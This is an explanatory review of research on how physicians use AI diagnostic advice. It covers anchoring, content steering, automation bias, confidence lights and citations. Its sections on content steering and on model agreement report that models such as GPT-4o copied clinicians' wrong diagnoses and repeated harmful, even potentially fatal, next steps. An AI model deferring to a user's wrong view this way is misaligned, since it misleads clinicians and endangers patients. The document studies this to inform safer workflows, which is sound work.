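Everett and colleagues credit their collaborative design for the improvement over the 2024 trial. But their trial had no group using ordinary GPT-4, and by then physicians had more experience with chatbots and OpenAI may have updated the model. The synthesis doesn't seem to have been essential either. The AI-first group did at least as well although its physicians could skip the synthesis, and the AI failed to display it in 10% of AI-second cases. A simpler explanation is that both workflows made physicians paste in the entire case, whereas in 2024 they decided what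 to ask.

### How the physician's opinion got into the AI's

While reviewing the transcripts, the researcher who ran the sessions noticed signs that the AI was not forming its opinion independently. The team took 29 cases from each workflow, matched by patient, and compared the AI's lists with answers that physicians had written unaided. The AI's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 3% of cases when it had not seen the physician's answers, and in 48% when it had. For next steps, complete overlap rose from 24% to 52%.

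The AI had been instructed to analyse the case before considering the physician's views. But a language model generates its reply from all the text it has been given, which already included the physician's answers, so the instruction does not remove their influence.

This undermines the synthesis, because where the AI and the physician agree, the AI may have taken its answer from the physician. In both groups, nearly all physicians said the AI's recommendations made them more confident in their diagnoses. In the AI-second group, some of that confidence may have come from seeing their own ideas repeated.

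The two workflows are harder to compare because physicians in the AI-second group formed their own opinion first but also received a different AI opinion, possibly a worse one. Either difference could explain their lower score on the final diagnosis and next steps.

Everett and colleagues suggest that both the physicians and the AI were prone to anchoring. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI in pathology, describes anchoring as giving too much weight to the first information received. Anchoring may have made the AI's answer more persuasive to physicians who saw it first, while the AI gave too much weight to the physician's answer when that came first. The trial directly measured only the AI's anchoring.

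### Expert and misleading input

Several of the same researchers then studied this effect on a larger scale, using simulated conversations. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) called it content steering and measured it by how much more of the clinician's content appeared in the AI's answer than if the AI had seen only the case.

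They used 61 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and eight models in 21 settings, which differed mainly in how much reasoning the model did before replying. Each model received each case in three forms, 20 times each:

- the case alone
- the case with an expert's diagnoses, including the right one, and the expert's next steps
- the case with misleading input, which was the same list without the right diagnosis, plus next steps that an inexperienced doctor might plausibly suggest.

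The instructions came from the earlier trial and told the model not to mimic the clinician. Another model, GPT-5.1, scored the answers, and a clinician checked samples of its scoring.

Expert input raised the share of answers containing the right diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points, and it helped in all 21 settings. Misleading input lowered the share by an average of 5.4 points, and the drop was statistically significant in 14 settings.

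Sharing an opinion with the AI is less useful than these averages suggest. The expert's list already contained the right diagnosis, so a model could improve just by copying it. A clinician who has already thought of a diagnosis learns little from seeing it on the AI's list too. Expert input also made models more likely to rank the right diagnosis first, which could help an undecided clinician. But clinicians who have missed the diagnosis need the most help, and their input makes the AI less likely to find it.

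The loss varied widely by model. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro lost almost none. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points without extra reasoning and 1.7 to 4.4 with higher reasoning settings. Most of these models now have successors, which may be harder to mislead.

The average loss probably understates the loss for new patients. Some models may have been trained on the older published cases, and a model that has learned the answer is harder to mislead. Lopez and colleagues raise this possibility, and their results support it. In the 17 settings where they could compare older and newer cases, misleading input lowered accuracy by about five points more on cases published after the model's training data ended. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in its basic setting, misleading input made almost no difference on older cases, but on newer ones it lowered the share of answers with the right diagnosis from 66.0%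 to 58.5%.

The researchers also gave GPT-4o the answers that physicians had written in the AI-second workflow. In 25 of the 92 sets of answers, covering five of the six cases, the physician had missed the right diagnosis. In three of those five cases, GPT-4o still included the right diagnosis every time. In the fourth, the share of its answers that included it fell from 100% when it worked from the case alone to 77.5% once it had the physicians' answers. In the fifth, where nine physicians had missed the diagnosis, the share fell from 90% to 2.2%. That last result comes from only one case, but a second opinion should help precisely when a physician has missed the diagnosis.

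### Harmful steps

Clinicians used a World Health Organization scale to rate how much each misleading next step could harm the patient, and judged 246 steps harmful. The table shows how many of these the models repeated, averaged over the 21 settings.

| Worst likely harm | Repeated in at least one of 20 answers | Repeated in more than half of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 58.4% | 21.8% |
| Moderate | 54.6% | 23.0% |
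| Severe | 41.0% | 9.7% |
| Death | 32.1% | 5.3% |

Because models repeated most of the harmful steps only some of the time, Lopez and colleagues propose a filter. A hospital's software would ask the model the same question many times and keep only the steps that appear in most of the answers. In their test, the filter removed about a fifth of the experts' good suggestions.

The filter's benefit is smaller than the table suggests. The middle column counts every harmful step that appeared in any of the 20 answers, but a clinician normally sees only one answer, which will usually not include a step that appears in just one of the 20. The fair comparison is between the filtered list and a single ordinary answer. The model might also have suggested some of these steps anyway. For the worst models, the filter left many dangerous steps in place. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 each repeated 78% of the potentially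 fatal steps at least once, and about 30% would still have passed the filter.

An easier measure is to change the wording of the prompt. The researchers tested three changes on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash: adding a statement that the clinician was not confident in their reasoning, telling the model that the user was inexperienced, and doing both. The changes recovered most or all of the accuracy lost to misleading input, and the models still benefited from expert input. The share of moderately harmful steps that the models repeated in more than half of their answers fell from 24.2% to 1.2%.

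The new wording had much less effect on the most dangerous suggestions. The share of potentially fatal steps repeated in more than half of the answers was already low, and fell only from 3.7% to 2.9%. GPT-5 repeated 41% of potentially fatal steps at least once with the original wording, and between 37% and 52% with the new versions.

A clinician who is confidently wrong will not express doubt, so the software would have to add a statement of doubt to every message, including those from clinicians who are right. The results suggest that this would reduce accuracy only slightly, since expert input still helped when the statement was attached.

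### What a model's agreement is worth

Clinicians can also argue with an AI after it has answered. To test how the model responds, Lopez and colleagues took conversations in which its list contained the right diagnosis and asked it to choose one. A simulated clinician then argued for the right diagnosis if the model had chosen wrongly, or for a plausible wrong one if it had chosen correctly. The results can be read like RAIR and RSR with the roles reversed, since they show how often the AI accepts a good correction and how often it resists a bad one.

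| Model | Switched when the clinician was right | Switched when the clinician was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| GPT-5 without extra reasoning | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-5 at its reasoning settings | 26–28% | 6–7% |

GPT-4o's agreement was almost no evidence that a clinician's diagnosis was correct, because the model switched to that diagnosis whether or not it was right. With more reasoning, GPT-5 was much less likely to abandon a correct diagnosis when challenged, but it also rejected most good corrections.

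Giving reasons did not have a consistent effect either. GPT-5 without extra reasoning dropped a correct diagnosis in 46% of cases when the clinician gave reasons for a wrong one, and in 17% when the clinician only asserted it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the opposite pattern, switching in 43% of cases when given reasons and 74% when given none. So when a model switches to a clinician's diagnosis, the clinician can't assume that their reasons were good.

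Lopez and colleagues recommend that clinicians get the AI's answer before typing in their own if the model changes its answer easily. If the model rarely changes its answer, they recommend treating that answer as a separate second opinion and not expecting further discussion to improve it.

### Should the clinician think first?

One argument for thinking first is about training. In *Don't let AI steal your first thought*, Nguyen argues that doctors learn to reason, and begin to take responsibility for a case, by making a first attempt at it, even a clumsy one. Trainees who always start from the AI's list practise editing instead, and may never learn to produce a list of their own, a problem called never-skilling. They would also be worse at checking the AI, because they can't notice that a diagnosis is missing unless they can think of it. Nguyen therefore wants the clinician to reason first,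 the AI to challenge that reasoning, and the clinician to make the final decision, an order close to the AI-second workflow.

The trial's scores seem to favour seeing the AI's opinion first. The AI-first group did as well overall as the other group, and better on the final diagnosis and next steps. They also took 57 seconds less per case, although that difference could be due to chance. These results give a busy physician no reason to form an opinion before seeing the AI's.

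But the scores don't show whether physicians used good judgement or copied the AI. A physician who submitted the AI's answers unchanged would have scored about 87% to 90%, higher than the average in either group. The AI-first group may have done better because the AI's list helped them think, or because they accepted more of it without thinking. Telling these explanations apart requires cases in which the AI is wrong, which researchers in Lahore later created on purpose.

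Data from ordinary practice have the same problem. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a systematic review, describes 102,059 online primary-care visits in which clinicians could see an AI's list of diagnoses. They chose a diagnosis from the list in 84.2% of visits and the AI's top-ranked diagnosis in 60.9%. The review treats these figures as a measure of agreement, not accuracy, because the clinicians could see the list when they chose.

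Having the physician answer before seeing the AI's opinion at least leaves a record of the physician's own answer, which is needed to calculate RAIR and RSR. If the AI goes first, nobody can tell what the physician would have concluded without it.

Each physician took part for only one hour, so the trial also could not show how either order affects judgement over time. Nguyen's argument concerns years of training but comes without data. Everett and colleagues found that years of experience made no significant difference to scores, but this doesn't show what the residents could do later without AI. A better test would assign trainees to one order for many months and then examine them without AI. For now, Nguyen's argument is most persuasive when applied to trainees, because they have not yet learned the skill and might fail to.

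Clinicians may be able to combine the two workflows by writing down their own view, giving the AI only the case, and then comparing the two answers. Neither opinion would influence the other before the comparison. This would meet Nguyen's demand that the clinician think first, and would follow the advice of Lopez and colleagues to get the AI's answer before typing in one's own. The trial was not designed to test this order, although some physicians in the AI-second group ended up following it by pasting in only the case.

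Even then, the AI's opinion would not be fully independent outside a trial. In the AI-first and AI-second workflows, researchers wrote the case summary and the physician pasted it in full. On a ward, the clinician decides what to type. A doctor who suspects a heart attack may describe the chest pain in detail and leave out the long flight that would have suggested a clot in the lung.

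## The Lahore trials: doctors given wrong advice on purpose

Only wrong advice can show whether a physician has checked an AI's answer or copied it, and a good model may give none in a set of six cases. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, a computer scientist at Lahore University of Management Sciences, and his colleagues therefore put errors into the advice in two trials with physicians in Pakistan. The first measured how much the errors harmed the physicians' performance, and the second tested a warning light meant to reduce that harm.

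### The first trial

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to check the output. Between June and August 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes (written patient cases). They could consult their normal references and, if they wished, ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the physicians got unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six vignettes. According to the trial's registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the errors were subtle but clinically significant, and a trained doctor should have been able to spot them.

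Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group they came from.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages understate how much flawed advice lowered accuracy in a single case, because the second group also had three cases with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those three, the second group chose the right diagnosis in about 62% of the flawed cases. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, and the errors can't have misled the rest. Among physicians who did consult it, accuracy in a flawed case would then be around 40 percentage points lower.

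The marking scheme changed before the results came out. The first registration, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify* (2025), gave two points for the best top diagnosis, and a later entry on MedPath gave 18. The overall score therefore depends much more on the top diagnosis than it did in the Stanford trials. The main finding doesn't depend on this change, since doctors did worse on the top diagnosis when it was scored separately.

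### The cost of bad advice and the value of good advice

Both groups had AI, and the comparison group's advice had no planted errors. The trial therefore measured the effect of wrong advice, but not the net effect of having AI, which would require a group without it.

Suppose right advice gains a physician *g* points compared with no AI, and wrong advice loses them *l* points. The Lahore trial estimates the sum, *g* + *l*, but neither part separately. Yet a hospital needs both parts, because AI raises average scores only as long as

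share of advice that is wrong < *g* ÷ (*g* + *l*)

Doubling the adjusted loss of 14 points, to allow for the three cases with sound advice, gives about 28 points. This total is the gain from good advice plus the loss from wrong advice. If the gain is 20 points, AI helps on average until 71% of its advice is wrong. If the gain is only five points, AI does net harm once more than 18% of its advice is wrong.

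Other studies suggest that both parts are substantial. In an earlier trial of 58 physicians by the same team, those who used GPT-4o scored 71% and those who used conventional resources scored 43%, according to LUMS, the team's university. Those physicians had also had AI training, according to the preprint, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*. So AI probably had a large net benefit for doctors like those in the Lahore trial, although scores from separate trials are not directly comparable.

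Wrong advice can still leave clinicians worse off than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice helped greatly and incorrect advice lowered accuracy below the unaided level. Sánchez describes a smaller study of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service. On cancers the AI had failed to mark, their median sensitivity was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. The researchers had filled the test set with AI errors, so the readers met far more of them than they would at work. But the result shows that an AI can mislead clinicians by marking nothing, because they may take an unmarked image as a sign that nothing is there.

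Planted errors also differ from the ones models make on their own. A model tends to fail on hard cases, which the physician might well have got wrong anyway, so its bad advice does little extra harm. Researchers can plant an error in a case that most physicians would have solved, which makes each error more harmful. In ordinary practice, clinicians seem to catch many machine errors. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious-disease consultations, cites a study of automated heart-tracing readings that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases and gave unnecessary drug treatment in 10%.

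### Does training protect doctors?

All the physicians in the trial had taken the 20-hour course, and they still lost 14 points. As Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group, so it could not estimate the effect of training. Untrained physicians might also have lost 14 points, or they might have lost 25.

To find out, researchers would have to randomise both the course and the errors, creating four groups: trained and untrained physicians, each with sound or flawed advice. The course would be a success if the gap in scores between sound and flawed advice were smaller among trained physicians, and they scored at least as well as untrained physicians when the advice was sound. A course that only taught physicians to distrust AI would also narrow the gap, by making them reject sound advice.

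*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) provides better evidence about professional experience. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to assign breast X-rays to BI-RADS categories, a standard scale that helps doctors decide on the next step in care. The radiologists believed that an AI was suggesting a category for each image, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

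| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years' practice, were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones. They were still wrong more often than right, though, and there were only five of them. A hospital that checked its radiologists' work only on cases its AI handled well would not notice the difference between a novice and an expert.

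The 30% error rate is artificial, and Sánchez notes that it is far higher than that of systems in clinical use. A lower rate would lead to fewer wrong readings overall, but the harm from each error could be smaller or larger than in the experiment, since radiologists who seldom see a mistake have less reason to look for one. The radiologists also knew that no patient would be affected. Because they always had a suggestion in view, this study can't separate *g* from *l* either.

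The results seem to conflict with those of Agarwal and colleagues, whose radiologists gave an AI's evidence only a quarter of its proper weight. The form of the advice may explain part of the difference. Agarwal's radiologists saw a probability, which they could combine with their own estimate to any degree, while Dratsch's saw a finished category that they could only accept or replace. If the form does matter, the same clinician may rely too little on one copilot and too much on another.

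### Is a colleague any safer?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, who study diagnostic reasoning, object to treating this as a special weakness towards machines, because bad information from a colleague also misleads doctors. An experiment that Sánchez cites supports them. The same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or from a human expert.

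If any adviser can mislead, a fall in accuracy after wrong advice is not enough reason to reject the adviser. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that the aim should depend on how accurate the clinician is compared with the AI, and on whether the two make different errors. These two questions divide clinical tasks into four zones, and the table gives the workflow that the arithmetic of disagreement supports in each.

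| | Mostly the same errors | Mostly different errors |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinician more accurate** | The clinician decides. The AI may save time but is of little use as a check. | The clinician decides first, then looks at the AI's answer for anything missed. |
| **AI more accurate** | The AI's answer stands. Routine review by a clinician adds little and may do harm. | The AI's answer is the starting point. The clinician overrides it only for a specific reason. |

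An invented example shows why the bottom row has two different workflows. The AI is right in 180 of 200 cases and the clinician in 150. If the clinician is wrong whenever the AI is wrong, the AI alone is right in 30 cases, and overriding it in any of them does harm. If their errors are independent, the AI alone is right in 45 cases and the clinician alone in 15. The AI's answer should still stand in most of these 60 disagreements. But a clinician who can recognise the 15, perhaps because the patient mentioned something that is not in the record, could raise the number of right answers from 180 to 195.

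Some writers think much of medicine is moving into the bottom row. A *JAMA* essay from August 2026, which Medical Economics summarises, argues that where AI alone is consistently better than physicians alone, having physicians correct its errors is likely to make results worse. Physicians Practice (2026) gives an example from Cedars-Sinai, a hospital group in Los Angeles, where an AI's treatment recommendations were optimal in 77.1% of 461 real cases and physicians' in 67.1%. These two figures can't show which column the task belongs in, because choosing perfectly between the AI's and the physicians' recommendations would give 77.1% if the physicians were right only where the AI was, and 100% if their errors never coincided.

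Under the framework, the best response to the Lahore result depends on how the physician and the AI compare. If the AI is clearly better, training physicians to resist it could reduce the harm from wrong advice but still lower their overall accuracy. The same training could be very useful where the physician is better or has information the AI lacks.

Applying it is harder, because a hospital needs clinicians' unaided answers to measure overlap and would have to repeat the measurement whenever the model changed. Cases within one task also vary, so an AI that is better at diagnosing chest pain in general may be worse for patients with an unusual history. The comparison with colleagues is also limited, because a popular model's mistake can affect similar patients in thousands of hospitals at once, while a colleague's mistake affects the patients of the few doctors who ask for advice.

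One way to avoid some disagreements is to give the AI and the doctor different tasks. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* describes a proposal in which, for example, AI assembles the relevant parts of the patient's record and the radiologist then interprets the images. An error in the assembled record could still mislead the radiologist.

### A traffic light for advice

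After the mammography study, Dratsch suggested several safeguards, including showing users the system's confidence in its output and making them feel accountable for their own decisions (RSNA, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, 2023). The second Lahore trial tested a version of the confidence display.

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 72 physicians trained in AI to two groups. All of them diagnosed six vignettes and could read advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three of the six. One group saw only the advice. The other also saw two cues: ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a coloured light rating each piece of advice.

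Three language models produced the rating. Each stated its confidence in the advice, and the average set the colour. The registry entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva gives the rules:

- red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual test accuracy
- orange if it was at or above that figure but below 100%
- green if it was 100%, with a standard warning still on display.

The group with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is encouraging, because the cues need no extra work from the physician and a hospital could add them to an existing system. But the estimate is imprecise, and a gain of 1.4 points would hardly justify the effort of adding them. The overall score also doesn't show whether physicians rejected more of the wrong advice, accepted more of the right advice, or both.

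The trial tested the two cues together, but the coloured light probably had more effect, because only the light could help physicians tell one case from another. The other cue, test accuracy, described ChatGPT's unaltered answers, whereas half of the advice in the trial contained a planted error. A physician who took that figure literally would have trusted the advice too much.

### When the raters share the error

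The three raters were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, each from a different company, but GPT-5.1 had also supplied the advice. This overlap matters little for a planted error, which the researchers wrote, but much more for an error GPT-5.1 makes by itself, because the model is then rating its own mistake.

Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 80%, so the light turns red when the average rating is below 80. For a patient with chest pain after a long flight, a researcher changes the suggested diagnosis from a clot in the lung to a strained muscle. The raters give the changed advice 20, 35 and 15. The average is 23, so the light turns red and the physician looks at the advice again.

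A second patient has a rare disease that resembles a common one, and ChatGPT names the common one. The raters were trained on much the same medical text, so they also score this answer highly, at 92, 95 and 94. The average of 94 produces an orange light, as would most correct advice, because green requires full confidence from all three raters. The light therefore gives the physician no warning, and the physician may take the 94 as confirmation from three independent sources when it is closer to a single opinion.

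A single dissenting rater may not be enough to turn the light red either. If two raters give 95, the third has to give less than 50. Averaging protects against one overconfident model, but it can also mask the low score of the one model that detected the problem.

Whether the light helps overall depends on how often this happens. As an invented example, suppose physicians miss 50% of wrong advice without a light. With one, they miss 20% of the errors that get a red light, but 90% of the rest, because they relax when there is no red light.

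| Errors that get no red light | Missed despite a red light | Missed with no red light | Total missed per 100 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in 100 | 18 | 9 | 27 |
| 30 in 100 | 14 | 27 | 41 |
| 60 in 100 | 8 | 54 | 62 |

The light does more harm than good once more than about 43% of errors fail to get a red light. The trial probably resembled the first row, because outside models can recognise a planted error fairly easily. Natural errors may be closer to the second row. In the test by Nkansah and colleagues, about 30% of Doctorina's errors came in cases that all the other AI systems got wrong. Models that fail on the same case don't always choose the same wrong answer, but they can't reliably correct one another.

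A hospital could reduce the overlap by leaving the adviser's own model out of the panel. It could also have the raters diagnose the case before they see the advice, and base the colour on how many reach the same answer. The experiments on content steering suggest that this would help, since models that see a proposed diagnosis tend to adopt it. Neither change would help with a fact missing from the record, because every rater works from the same text. A trial of the improved light would need errors that models made in ordinary use, including some that every model on the panel made.

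## The dermatology citation study: do sources and explanations help doctors judge an answer

A coloured light can signal that an answer may be wrong, but it doesn't help a physician check. A citation might, because the physician can read the source and see whether it supports the answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues studied how physicians used an AI's citations when deciding whether to accept its advice on skin disease. Physicians who thought a citation supported the advice were much more likely to correct their own mistakes, but also much more likely to give up a right answer when the AI was wrong.

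### How CORA finds its sources

CORA (Citation-Oriented Retrieval Assistant) searches a library before it answers, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. For this experiment the library held 72 European clinical guidelines and a standard dermatology textbook. Each question went through five steps:

1. A language model planned the search, sometimes splitting the question into two or three narrower ones.
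2. The software retrieved the 50 passages closest in meaning to the query.
3. The model judged whether the passages were enough to answer the question. If not, it listed what was missing, rewrote the query and searched again, for up to three rounds in all.
4. A ranking program picked the ten most relevant passages.
5. Another model, Llama-4 Scout, chose an answer using only those passages and listed the ones it had used.

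CORA answered with only the letter of a multiple-choice option. It did not explain how the passages related to that option, so the physicians had to work this out themselves.

Searching improved the models' accuracy on existing exam questions by only 1.4 percentage points for Llama 4 and 0.3 for GPT-5. On questions based on case reports published after the models' training ended, it added 10.9 and 3.4 points. These figures cover only the questions for which CORA rated the evidence it found as sufficient, which was less than half of each set. The researchers drew the physicians' questions from the same pool, so the physicians never saw the advice CORA would give after a failed search.

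### What the physicians did with the advice

The 46 physicians came from 21 countries, and all but three had finished their specialist training. Each answered 16 questions, for a total of 736 decisions. For every question, the physician first chose an answer alone, then saw CORA's answer with the cited passages, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and kept or changed the original choice.

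The researchers told physicians to judge how well a passage supported the answer separately from whether they believed the answer, and repeated this instruction above every rating. They highlighted the relevant sentences so that physicians wouldn't overlook them in a long passage. They also hid the names of the guidelines and the textbook, because a famous source might have influenced the ratings.

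The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved and one got worse. Together they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. The published counts are enough to calculate the four outcomes that define appropriate reliance.

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Physician right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
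| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |
| All decisions | | 736 | 608 |

RAIR was therefore 110 out of 171, or 64.3%, and RSR was 31 out of 48, or 64.6%. Only 17 of the 23 lost answers count against RSR. In the other six, the physician abandoned a right answer that CORA had also given, so wrong advice can't explain the change.

These physicians would have scored higher if they had always copied CORA, because CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%). Choosing perfectly between their own answers and CORA's would have given them 692 right answers (94.0%).

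As in Stanford's AI-second workflow, some of the improvement may have come just from taking a second look.

### When a citation seemed to support the answer

Chanda and colleagues split the overall RAIR and RSR by whether the physician had judged at least one citation to support CORA's answer, and found a sharp difference.

| | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
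|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first: switched to the right answer (RAIR) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right at first: kept the right answer (RSR) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians were more likely to follow advice when the citations seemed to support it, whether the advice was good or bad. This can do harm because physicians saw support for 23 of the 48 wrong answers in the table (48%), compared with 121 of the 171 right ones (71%). Apparent support therefore had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5 (71 ÷ 48).

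In these disagreements, CORA was right 84% of the time when a citation seemed supportive and 67% of the time when none did. Physicians gave apparent support more weight than this difference justified. They switched from wrong to right or from right to wrong in 75% of the disagreements with apparent support, and in 25% of those without it.

In the column without apparent support, physicians resisted nearly all the wrong advice, but they also turned down 33 right answers and stayed wrong. They ended up right in 40 of those 75 decisions, and would have been right in 50 if they had always taken CORA's answer. Chanda and colleagues put most emphasis on the danger of well-supported errors, and losing a right answer may well be worse than failing to correct a wrong one. But under-reliance was more common. Over both columns, physicians failed to take up 61 right answers from CORA and gave up 17 right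 answers of their own.

Three physicians rated the citations for each of 192 questions. The published percentages imply that CORA got 24 of these questions wrong, and that for 11 of the 24, at least two of the three physicians thought a citation supported CORA's answer.

A passage can be about the right disease and still not show that the answer is correct. One of the study's questions concerned two forms of rosacea, a skin condition of the face. Both forms cause redness, but pimple-like bumps are typical of only one. A passage about redness therefore does little to help a physician choose between them (its likelihood ratio is about one). A physician who reads it after seeing CORA's answer may notice only that it fits. This mistake is easy to make because CORA retrieves passages that resemble the question, and these are usually on the right topic whether or not the answer is correct.

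### Does the citation cause the switch?

The researchers recorded how well each physician thought the citations supported CORA's answer, but they did not control the level of support. The physicians gave these ratings after seeing the answer. One who already found it convincing might have rated the cited passages generously and then switched to it, and the results would look much the same as if the citations had persuaded them. The study shows that perceived support predicts reliance, but it can't show how much of that reliance the citations caused.

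To find out, Chanda and colleagues propose testing right and wrong answers under four conditions: with passages that prove the answer, passages that only match its topic, passages that contradict it, and no passages. This experiment would also show whether citations are better than none, which the CORA study couldn't test because every participant saw them.

The most alarming figure, an RSR of 34.8%, comes from just 23 decisions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 17% to 53%. If four more physicians had kept their answers, the RSR would have been 52%. The gap between 34.8% and 92% is probably too large to be due to chance alone, but a hospital shouldn't use either figure to predict its own error rate.

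The setting was also artificial, because the multiple-choice questions always included the right answer among the options, and a patient's record does not. The researchers chose Llama-4 Scout because a hospital can run it on its own computers, but GPT-5 was more accurate in their tests. A more accurate model would give physicians less wrong advice, though its remaining errors might be harder to spot.

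Busy clinicians might do worse than these physicians, who had to rate every passage before continuing. Chanda and colleagues cite an experiment in which people reported more trust in an AI's answers when they came with citations, even randomly chosen ones. Those people were not experts, but doctors' impressions may also be unreliable. *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (2026), a study of AI answers to difficult medical questions, found no correlation between physicians' satisfaction with an answer and the measured quality of its citations.

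### Pictures of where the AI looked

Citations are a recent attempt to help clinicians trust AI appropriately by showing them the basis for its advice, but the idea is older. The US Food and Drug Administration had already called for AI software to let clinicians review its reasoning when Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published a test of the idea in *JAMA* in 2023. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, 457 hospital clinicians judged whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Half saw only the AI's ratings, while the rest also saw a heatmap, which colours the parts of the chest X-ray that most influenced the AI.

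The researchers had deliberately trained some of the models to be biased. One, for example, rated any patient aged 80 or older as highly likely to have pneumonia, and its heatmap highlighted signs of low bone density, which indicate age rather than pneumonia.

| | Change in accuracy without heatmap | Change in accuracy with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AI | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased AI | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

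The changes are measured from the 73% that clinicians achieved without AI. With the biased models, the heatmap recovered only about two of the 11 points lost, a difference that could be due to chance. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had meant the faulty heatmaps to be obvious, showing that the AI relied only on areas unrelated to the disease. She had expected clinicians to notice this and ignore the AI's ratings.

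The heatmaps contained the information needed to catch the error, but to use it, a clinician had to know what the colours meant, recognise that the AI had relied on the wrong part of the image, and conclude that its rating was worthless. The participants were not imaging specialists, and radiologists might have done better. Even for an expert, a heatmap shows which part of the image the AI used but not how that part led to its rating. Pneumonia and heart failure, for example, can affect the same part of a lung, so a heatmap highlighting that area could fit either diagnosis.

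Heatmaps do not seem to add much when the AI is good, either. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant.

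### Reasons in words

Language models can explain their answers in sentences, which a clinician can compare with the patient's findings. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested this with 101 US radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and one or two scans. The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to work alone or with one of three forms of advice from GPT-4, and did not correct the model's errors.

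| Advice shown | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI (95% confidence interval) | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses with brief reasons | 65% for the top diagnosis | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 91–94% | 30% |

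The results varied within each range depending on whether the explanation itself was correct. "Followed" means the radiologist's diagnosis matched GPT-4's top one, which could also happen if the radiologist made the same mistake independently.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists judge whether the advice was right, but their results support this only in comparison with the ranked list. Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with the reasoning (30%) as with a bare diagnosis (25–31%), so the reasoning did not noticeably help them catch errors.

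Radiologists also followed a correct diagnosis 94.0% of the time when the reasoning behind it was wrong, and 90.8% of the time when it was sound. If they had been checking the reasoning, the errors should have led some of them to doubt the diagnosis. Perhaps they recognised the diagnosis from the scan and paid little attention to the reasoning.

The radiologists may also have gained so much because GPT-4 gave better advice when asked to reason step by step. Their lead over the other groups remained after a statistical adjustment for this, but disappeared when the researchers looked only at cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in all three formats. That comparison left out many of the cases where advice could have made a difference. There is also little evidence on errors, because GPT-4's step-by-step answers were wrong in only four of the 20 cases.

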